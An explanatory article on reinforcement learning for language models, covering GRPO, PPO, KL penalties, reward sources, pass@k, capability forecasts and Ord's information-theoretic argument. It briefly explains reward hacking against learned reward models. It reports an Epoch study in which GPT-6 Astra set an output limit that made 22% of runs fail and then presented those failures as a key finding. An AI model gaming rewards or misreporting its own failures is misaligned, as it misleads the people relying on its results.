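# Reinforcement learning for language models: its record against sceptics and the design of rewards

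## How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods that train a system by trial and error. The system acts, each action is scored with a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward actions more likely. For a long time, researchers used RL mainly for games and robots. For a language model, the action is a piece of text. RL is the stage of training that makes a model that already writes fluently better at solving problems and at answering in ways people want.

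A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers first train it on a huge body of text, mostly from the web. They adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model has learned a great deal, but it continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. Given the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the calendar for 2009.

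After the original training on text, developers usually do supervised fine-tuning, which is the same next-token training on a smaller set of good answers. RL comes next. It was once a small final step, but Lambert (2026) said in a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, that it now uses more computing power than the original training.

### What the model learns from

Next-token training and RL adjust the same parameters but use different information. In next-token training, every position in a document has a known right answer, so a document of a thousand tokens supplies a thousand corrections, but somebody must already have written the document.

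In RL, the model learns from text it writes itself. It makes a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, which includes its written reasoning and any use of tools, and the attempt is then scored with a single number. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning may receive only a 1 or a 0. That is very little information per token, but it is about the model's own attempts, including its mistakes. The developer needs a way to check whether an answer is right but doesn't need to know how to solve the problem.

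RL researchers call the model in training the policy, because mathematically it is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained a model called R1-Zero by RL directly from a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning in between (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Each training step used 32 questions from mathematics, coding and logic. The policy wrote 16 rollouts for each question, 512 in all, and each could run to 32,768 tokens (65,536 late in the run). The model was instructed, through a template, to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program compared each mathematical answer with the known solution, or ran the submitted code against test cases, and a second check scored whether the rollout kept to the format. The reward was the sum of the two scores. DeepSeek then updated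 the parameters and moved on to the next 32 questions, repeating this for 10,400 steps.

The update follows a rule called the policy gradient:

∇J = E[ (r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

J is the expected reward, which training tries to raise, and ∇J is the change in the parameters that raises it fastest. On the right, x is a prompt, y is a rollout, and π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives that rollout. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make the rollout more likely. The bracket, reward r minus a baseline b, sets how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. The rollout becomes more likely when the bracket is positive and less likely when it is negative. E means an average over many prompts and rollouts.

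Training differentiates the policy's probabilities but not the reward, so the reward can be a black box, such as a test suite, a human rating or another model's score.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 10 and the policy usually gets about 7 on some prompt. Without a baseline, the update raises the probability even of a rollout that scores 6, and the policy improves only because a rollout that scores 9 gets a somewhat larger increase. In a small sample, chance can outweigh that difference. With a baseline of 7, the update lowers the probability of the rollout that scores 6 and raises that of the one that scores 9. The subtraction does not bias the result, because probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are. The average of ∇ log π over the policy's own rollouts is therefore zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a baseline that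 depends only on the prompt. The difference between the reward and the baseline is called the advantage.

### GRPO: the group supplies the baseline

Algorithms differ mostly in where they get the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes it from the other rollouts for the same prompt. With G rollouts in the group, rollout i has the advantage

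A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary.

Take eight answers to one question, two of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. The two upward pushes and the six downward ones cancel exactly. (Some software computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G, which gives +1.62 and −0.54; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.) Other groups of eight come out like this:

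| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

The update strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations guard against dividing by it. Questions that are far too hard or far too easy therefore use computing time without training the model.

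This problem arises in practice, and it gets worse as training succeeds. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reported that the share of questions with all-correct groups kept growing during training, so fewer questions in each batch had any effect. The team discarded every question whose rollouts were all right or all wrong, and kept sampling until the batch was full. This raised their model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. It was the last of several changes to a plain GRPO run that had scored only 30%, so the name of an algorithm alone is a poor guide to how well a run will perform.

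The division by the standard deviation is also disputed. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits it on the ground that it gives too much weight to questions on which nearly all answers agree. With the division, a group with one correct answer in sixteen exerts about half as much total push as an evenly split group, compared with less than a quarter without it. Whether the extra weight is a flaw depends on the question. One success in sixteen may be luck, but it may also be the most useful rollout in the batch, and Lambert counts the loss of such signals as the variant's drawback.

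GRPO, in its usual form, makes a cruder simplification by giving every token of a rollout the same advantage. If a long solution contains fifty sound steps and one slip that spoils the answer, the update makes all of it less likely. The method relies on sound steps also appearing in successful rollouts, so that over many groups they should become more likely on average. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which requires a model that can grade steps.

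### Clipping, PPO and the critic

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so developers generate many at once and use them for several updates. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 batches and made one update per batch. By the last batch, the policy differed slightly from the one that had generated the rollouts. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by a ratio, the probability under the current policy divided by the probability under the old one.

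That ratio can move far from 1, and a single large update can ruin a policy. The usual remedy is taken from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO clips the ratio to a band around 1, so that an update gains nothing more by moving a probability beyond the band. With the common setting of 0.2, a token's probability can rise by about a fifth before it reaches the limit. *DAPO* points out that a token at 0.9 can therefore rise all the way to 1, while a token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012, so unusual lines of reasoning are slow to become more likely. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28. DeepSeek used a setting of 10 in the first RL stage of R1, the successor to R1-Zero, after finding that low values cut off the gradient for many tokens.

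PPO instead gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which is trained to predict from a partly written answer what reward the finished answer will earn. If the prediction rises after some passage, that passage gets credit, so PPO can tell good tokens from bad ones within one rollout. *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* distinguishes the critic from the reward model, which scores complete answers and typically stays fixed. The critic evaluates partial answers and keeps changing during training. *DeepSeekMath* gave two reasons for doing without a critic. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to train accurately for every token when only the last one carries a reward.

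After DeepSeek-R1, most open-source projects dropped the critic too. Whether that was the right choice depends on the batch size, the number of rollouts used in each update. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI's research group Scale Labs, compared PPO and GRPO over more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally led when batches were small, and GRPO caught up as they grew. On short mathematics problems, GRPO at 1,024 rollouts per update overtook a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic, but it only matched versions that relied on it lightly. On long tasks in a computer terminal, GRPO caught up with PPO at 2,048 rollouts, the largest batch tested.

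The explanation is a trade-off between noise and bias. A critic makes each estimate of the gradient less noisy, but its prediction errors bias the estimate. A larger batch reduces the noise but not the bias. Wei and colleagues also found that the critic was worth the extra computation when computing power was scarce, and that GRPO could match PPO with less computation once computing power was plentiful. Their language models had only three and four billion parameters, and the terminal result comes from one training run per setting, so the crossover points may not hold for the largest models.

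### The penalty for drifting away

A policy that chases reward can move far from the model it started as. The usual restraint is to subtract a penalty from the objective:

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it was before RL. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is computed by dividing the policy's probability for each answer it writes by the reference model's probability for the same answer, taking the logarithm, and averaging over answers. The result is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the policy favours text that the reference model would rarely write. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, which also replaced the reference model with the latest policy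 every 400 steps, so the already weak penalty applied only to divergence since the last replacement.

*DeepSeekMath* describes the penalty as the standard protection against over-optimizing a reward model. A learned reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on. Its errors grow as answers become less like these, and training a policy to maximize reward will lead it to exploit those errors. This is one way reward hacking happens, where a policy raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

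Many recent runs drop the penalty. Lambert notes that its use has declined as work has shifted to reasoning, and that many adaptations of older code switch it off entirely. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, is one example. *DAPO* argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. Its reward was also a plain check of the final answer. The case for dropping the penalty looks much weaker when the reward comes from a learned model, which the policy can fool. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that without the penalty a policy may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text.

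*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the penalty also preserves variety. When the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives many different correct answers. A small penalty favours the policy that keeps the correct answers in the proportions they had in the starting model.

### Where the reward comes from

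The update works in the same way whatever produces the reward. There are three main sources.

An automatic check, or verifier, is a program that decides whether the answer is right. For a mathematics problem, it may only compare two numbers. Even that takes preparation. *DAPO* rewrote questions so that every answer was a whole number, because programs often misread formulas.

A learned reward model is a neural network that scores answers. It is usually trained on many pairs of answers, with a record of which answer in each pair people preferred. It can score a letter of condolence as easily as a proof, but it is predicting human approval and can be wrong.

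The third source is a judge, a language model instructed to grade answers against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Developers use judges for open-ended tasks such as advice or essays, which have no single correct answer that a program could check.

The field has two main categories, named for the source of the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of human preferences. RLHF was used to train the first ChatGPT, and its classic form has three steps: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model on human comparisons, and PPO against that reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness. Either can use PPO or GRPO as its algorithm. One model can be trained with both kinds of reward, as R1 was, with rules for reasoning problems and learned reward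 models for general requests. A judge with a rubric fits neither category well, because no person needs to compare the answers and no program determines whether they are right.

### Pass@k

Much of the argument about what RL achieves turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then

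pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

since (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k tries fail. At p = 2%, one try succeeds 2% of the time, ten tries succeed about 18% of the time and a hundred about 87%.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) brought the measure into wide use with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had had a 28.8% chance per sample, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them, so the success rate must have varied widely between problems. The paper gives three example problems, with success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At the lowest of these rates, a hundred samples have only a 39% chance of including a correct solution.

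Estimating pass@k takes some care. The obvious method is to measure p on a few samples and put it into the formula, but this gives results that are too low on average: a problem with a true p of 2% will often show no success in ten tries, and the formula then returns zero for every k. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that k samples picked at random from the 200 would include a correct one:

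1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The samples have to be independent draws from the model, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses because some evaluations have counted the test cases of a single program as if they were separate attempts.

A high pass@100 shows that a model can produce correct answers, but it does not make the model useful to someone who sees only one answer and cannot check it. Researchers therefore compare pass@1 with pass@k before and after RL when they argue about whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

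The formula also gives the chance that a GRPO group contains at least one success. For a problem with p = 2%, that chance is 28% for a group of 16 rollouts and 73% for a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used. If the policy solves a problem once in ten thousand tries, only about one in 625 groups of 16 contains a correct answer to reinforce.

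## Sceptics' predictions and the record of released models

RL can only reinforce what a policy already sometimes gets right, and until about 2024 language models seem to have solved hard problems too rarely for RL to help much. Researchers who doubted RL could point to years of weak results. Their predictions about mathematics and programming have mostly proved wrong, but their doubts about tasks that no program can check have been much more accurate.

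### From the cherry on the cake to o1

In 2016 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake in a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In his comparison, a system does most of its learning from unlabelled data, which is the bulk of the cake. Learning from labelled examples is the icing, and "the cherry on the cake is reinforcement learning". This fitted the first chatbots well, since their training was mostly next-token prediction, followed by some fine-tuning on good answers and a little RLHF.

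Early attempts to get more out of RL had given sceptics little reason to change their view. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, traces work on problems with checkable answers back to 2022, when methods such as STaR began to train models on reasoning that had ended in a correct answer. These methods did not scale as later ones did, or they improved mathematics and code at the expense of the model's other abilities. Other papers documented how hard RL results were to reproduce. Lambert adds that, according to several sources, RL for reasoning became viable only with the leading models of about 2024 onwards. If that is right, the sceptics interpreted the early experiments correctly, but the experiments used models that were too weak.

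Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a narrower objection in August 2024, quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2024). Karpathy called the reward model in RLHF "just a vibe check" because it predicts what human raters will like and does not measure whether an answer solves the problem. A policy trained against it for too long learns to exploit it. Karpathy argued that proper RL needs something equivalent to winning a game, and wrote that nobody had convincingly shown production-grade RL of that kind on a language model "in an open domain, at scale". Karpathy asked what the objective reward would be for summarizing an article, answering a vague question about installing software, telling a joke, or rewriting Java code in Python.

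About a month later OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by RL to write out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME 2024 with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, the company's leading model until then, solved 12%. This was RL at scale in a commercial product, and it contradicted the conclusion many readers would have drawn from Karpathy's statement, that RL on language models would stay small. But o1 did not refute the statement itself, which was about open domains, because its gains were mainly in mathematics, programming and science, where answers can be checked.

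Two of Karpathy's four examples also look easier to score now. A program can run the Java and Python versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, and a model with computer access can test the installation. The joke and the summary are as hard to score objectively as they were in 2024, so the objection still applies to tasks like those.

### R1-Zero: one model before and after RL

OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1, and o1 may differ from GPT-4o in many ways, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of RL. DeepSeek's release of R1 and R1-Zero in January 2025 gave outsiders better evidence. DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model to make R1-Zero, so comparing scores before and after training isolates the effect of RL.

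The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, averaged over single attempts, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during RL. The later version in *Nature* gives the final score as 77.9%. When DeepSeek sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one, the score was 86.7%. AIME 2024 has only thirty problems, but a rise of 55 to 62 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance.

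This result refutes the strong form of the sceptical view, that RL could only polish a language model's style, but it doesn't show how the model improved. In *RL for LLMs*, slides for a Stanford course, the OpenAI researcher Brown points out that R1-Zero's accuracy and response length rose together during training. By the end, RL had taught the model to use much more computation on each problem, and to use it well. A score after RL therefore reflects both the new parameters and the longer reasoning.

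### How much of training is now RL

R1's RL run was small by later standards. Lambert set it beside two models from American start-ups, Reflection's Beam and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, and compared the GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) that each developer spent on pretraining and on RL:

| Model | Released | Pretraining, GPU-hours | RL, GPU-hours | RL relative to pretraining |
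|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam | October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | about 0.11 million (estimated) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimated) |

The Beam figures follow from the size of the clusters. Pretraining used 6,144 processors for just under four weeks, and RL then used 10,500 for four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts. For Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines disclosed how long pretraining took but not how many processors it used, so Lambert had to estimate. The ratio of four is also due in large part to a very short pretraining run of under three days. Inkling's RL run used only about three times as many GPU-hours as R1's, while Beam's used about fifty times as many, on newer chips.

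Lambert notes that GPU-hours overstate RL's share of the computation. In pretraining, a processor handles all the tokens of a document at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. Much of the time in RL goes on sampling, where the model has to produce each token before it can start on the next, and the processor spends much of that time moving data in and out of memory. If, for illustration, the chips reached 40% of their maximum speed in pretraining and averaged 10% over an RL run, Beam's 1.7 hours of RL for each hour of pretraining would involve only about 0.4 times as many calculations as the pretraining. RL may therefore take most of the machine time and money without doing most of the arithmetic.

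The same shift appears across whole companies. Lambert reproduces a chart from the research firm SemiAnalysis that shows how OpenAI and Anthropic use their combined computing power. Pretraining's share falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while the share for post-training, which includes RL, rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

LeCun's comparison of RL to the cherry on a cake no longer describes where developers put their effort. Lambert now calls RL a "load-bearing component" of the training of leading models. But LeCun was talking about learning, which the amount of computing used does not measure. His claim about learning still stands, because RL gets so little information from each token that heavy use of computing is roughly what one would expect from his view.

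### Time horizons

The most widely cited measure of progress since o1 is the 50% time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the time that humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. For each model, it then fitted a curve in which success falls as human time rises, and found the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of five hours therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works.

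In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (about 110 days). Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had calculated slower doubling times of roughly 210 days over the longer run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Progress sped up while RL grew from a small fraction of training to more than half.

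In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth in time horizons before 2025 was therefore less impressive than it looked. All the growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes, where Fithian found METR's assumption close to correct.

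*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined another weakness, the uncertainty in the human times. METR had few human attempts at some tasks and had to guess the time where nobody succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether METR's strongest people did the hardest tasks, which could bias the trend itself. On present evidence, the growth rate is better established than the 27-hour horizon, which is a rough estimate.

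### Who missed, and by how much

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it too, but by less. The heads of AI companies were the main group that overestimated it, and only slightly. Things they expected within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen.

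| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd, higher than most: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd, well above average: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

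The predictions were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd, who had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, writes that AI seems to have solved the problem, though formal validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, had predicted such a result in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called that forecast "pure fantasy". If the solution holds up, Marcus was clearly wrong, while LeCun and Karpathy have not been refuted outright.

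Todd gives two reasons for having predicted slower progress than occurred. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts fell midway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread benchmark scores. On the steep part of a curve, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark that seems stuck near zero may soon be solved.

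Some forecasts did not need correcting upwards. Most forecasters had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd counts that as right. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates the risk of correcting too far. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest METR horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, a new Claude model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's estimate of 27 hours, on a harder set of tasks, is close to the original forecast.

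These forecasts were all about AI in general, and they show that informed people underestimated what companies would achieve with all methods combined. They bear on RL only in that forecasters missed by the most on benchmarks where a program can check the answer.

### Where the gains are smaller

If RL with automatic checks caused much of the recent acceleration, progress should have sped up less where such checks are unavailable. An analysis by the research group Epoch AI provides some evidence for this. It found acceleration on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. A fourth, WeirdML V2, did not show the same speed-up. Epoch suggests this is because models take that test without outside tools, and recent RL has not focused on working that way. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change of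 pace.

METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found improvement on hard-to-score tasks, so models are behind in these areas but still improving.

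Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's employees do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results on the criteria Epoch would apply to a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed taste or judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples to copy from, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

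A second round in November covered newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

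These results support the narrow version of Karpathy's doubt, but Epoch's standard is high and the sample is one small organization. Work that scores 65% fails by that standard but would still save many people time. Epoch also dropped a simple charting task from the first round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the remaining tasks are skewed toward ones that models fail.

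*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a much wider gap, using figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, horizons estimated for the same models from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's comparison uses estimates built from benchmark scores, and METR's tasks are self-contained, while work inside a company rarely is. Even so, a factor of 30 is too large to be explained by uncertainty in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. A horizon measured on checkable tasks is a poor guide to how long a job people can give a model at work.

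### Should the next scale-up beat the trend?

By 2025 some optimists were making a new argument, that capabilities would jump once companies had good RL environments (the tasks and automatic checks on which a model practises). They said RL runs until then had used poor environments because companies could not find enough good ones quickly.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replies in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that better environments are already "priced into" the trend. Companies had been improving their environments all along, and this probably produced a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. A smooth trend is the sum of many advances that each feel enormous to the people who make them, and progress would slow without a steady supply of them. Redwood counts perhaps two advances in about twenty years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning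 at scale, and possibly large-scale pretraining on text. It thinks RL and reasoning models sped up progress somewhat in 2025, but it does not count them among these breaks.

Even if companies neglected environments until recently, Redwood argues that the effort they now put into them has to come from other work that was nearly as productive. Models might soon build environments for themselves, but they would first help people build mediocre ones, so the benefit should arrive gradually. And if companies have been botching their largest training runs, fixing the mistakes would increase effective computing power at most fourfold, which Redwood equates with about half a year of ordinary progress.

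Greenblatt's figures from August 2025 fit this argument. Greenblatt had thought there was a real possibility of an eight-hour horizon by that summer if companies greatly scaled up RL. They did scale it up, and progress was somewhat faster than before, but there was no very large jump.

Progress since then has been faster than Redwood's naive extrapolation, which had models doing month-long tasks, if easily checked and self-contained, about three years later, in 2028. At 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the length of task that models can do would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in nine or ten months, in the autumn of 2027. As Redwood expected, there was no sudden break, but the trend has become steeper. What counts as "priced in" also depends on which trend one extrapolates. Two people could have accepted Redwood's reasoning and reached very different forecasts if one extrapolated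 from 2019–2024 and the other from 2024 onwards, and Todd went wrong on this choice.

When RL took 5% of a company's computing power, the company could increase that share tenfold by moving processors from other work, but at 55% it cannot even double the share. Further growth in RL has to come from larger budgets or better methods. The philosopher Toby Ord forecast that scaling RL would soon become too expensive, and whether he is right depends on how much each increase in computation improves the models.

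### What can be credited to RL

The record of released models does not show how much of their improvement came from RL alone. Todd argued in early 2025 that progress had four drivers (pretraining, RL, more computation at answer time, and the software that lets a model act as an agent), and has since found that all four kept working. Companies usually change several of them at once when they release a new model.

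Much of the difficulty comes from computation at answer time. Brown gives the example of Minerva, a Google model from before the reasoning era, whose score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% without retraining when researchers sampled many solutions and took the most common answer. In Brown's account, the time systems spend on a problem has since grown from seconds for o1 to minutes for o3, hours for the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and days or weeks for today's agent systems. RL made such long reasoning productive, but a 2026 system given seconds would not perform as well as it would given a week.

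Before-and-after comparisons like R1-Zero's have also become harder to make. Developers now include written reasoning in the data a model trains on before RL, and Lambert doubts that a true base model, with hardly any ability to reason step by step, still exists. A model that already reasons step by step before RL will seem to gain less from it. But some of that written reasoning comes from earlier models trained with RL, so part of the gain credited to this data is due to RL.

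## What more reinforcement learning compute buys: theory and measurement

RL now takes a large share of AI companies' computing power, so it matters a lot how much a model gains from ten times more RL compute. The record of released models is not enough to tell. Toby Ord has argued from theory and from OpenAI's graphs that the return is very poor. Controlled training runs on smaller models have produced more mixed results.

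### At most one bit per rollout

Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in October 2025, compares how much information a model can receive per token it processes. The unit is the bit, the information in the result of one fair coin toss.

In pretraining, the model guesses the next token and then sees the correct one. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so the model can learn at most that much from each token. It actually learns less because text is predictable. Token frequencies alone reduce the figure to about 11 bits, and a well-trained model also uses the context, which reduces it to about 3. As a rough check, Ord divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's parameters, about 30 trillion bits, by its roughly 10 trillion training tokens, and also gets 3 bits per token.

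In RL with a pass/fail reward, the model writes an entire rollout before it receives anything. How much the result then tells it depends on how uncertain the result was. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the average information in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Bits per rollout |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 |

At a 1% success rate, each success provides 6.6 bits and each failure about 0.014, for an average of about 0.08 bits per try. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99% of the time also averages about 0.08 bits. This is a problem for developers who want to make a fairly reliable model very reliable.

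Rollouts are also long. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and its May 2025 update used about 23,000. A rollout that yields one bit over 10,000 tokens provides 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. Ord guesses that a rollout uses a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, which would increase the ratio to about three million.

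Ord's best guess is that RL has worked so well despite the shortage of information because the shortage limits how broadly a model learns, not how deeply. DeepMind's agents became superhuman at single games through RL, but training on one Atari game usually got in the way of learning another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of topics that nobody selected. Ord therefore expects models to keep improving at whatever companies train them on, with fewer unplanned abilities appearing elsewhere. Models have progressed much faster on checkable tasks than on other work, which fits this hypothesis, but the lack of good rewards for other work would produce the same gap.

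Ord calls these figures ceilings. A model may not absorb all the information available in pretraining, and a reward that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit.

### What a count of bits leaves out

Even if the count is right, it does not show that RL scales badly. Researchers normally plot performance against the logarithm of compute. If RL needed exactly 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same information at every stage, its curve would shift four powers of ten to the right but keep the same slope. RL would start far behind, but each further tenfold increase in compute would improve performance as much as it would have without the shift. The curve would be flatter only if the ratio grew during training.

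The computation needed for each update may well grow, because reasoning models tend to write longer rollouts as they train, and each rollout still ends in a single reward. If length rises in proportion to the number of updates, total computation rises with the square of that number. With a hundred times as much computation, a developer can then make only ten times as many updates. If performance follows the logarithm of the number of updates, its curve against the logarithm of computation is half as steep as it would be with rollouts of constant length. Developers can reduce this effect by limiting rollout length.

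Bits also differ in how much they improve a model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a July 2026 essay, notes that RL often brings strong gains within ten updates, which is practically impossible in pretraining. At R1-Zero's batch size, ten updates provide at most 5,120 bits about correctness. R1-Zero's whole run of 10,400 updates, which brought the large gains on AIME, provided at most 5.3 million bits, or less than 0.7 megabytes.

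The essay's explanation is that most of what pretraining teaches is irrelevant to any particular task. The exact wording of a sentence hardly matters for solving a problem, so most of the corrections made in pretraining are noise for that purpose. The reward, by contrast, concerns only the task. Ord concedes a version of this, giving the wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board as an example of information with little value.

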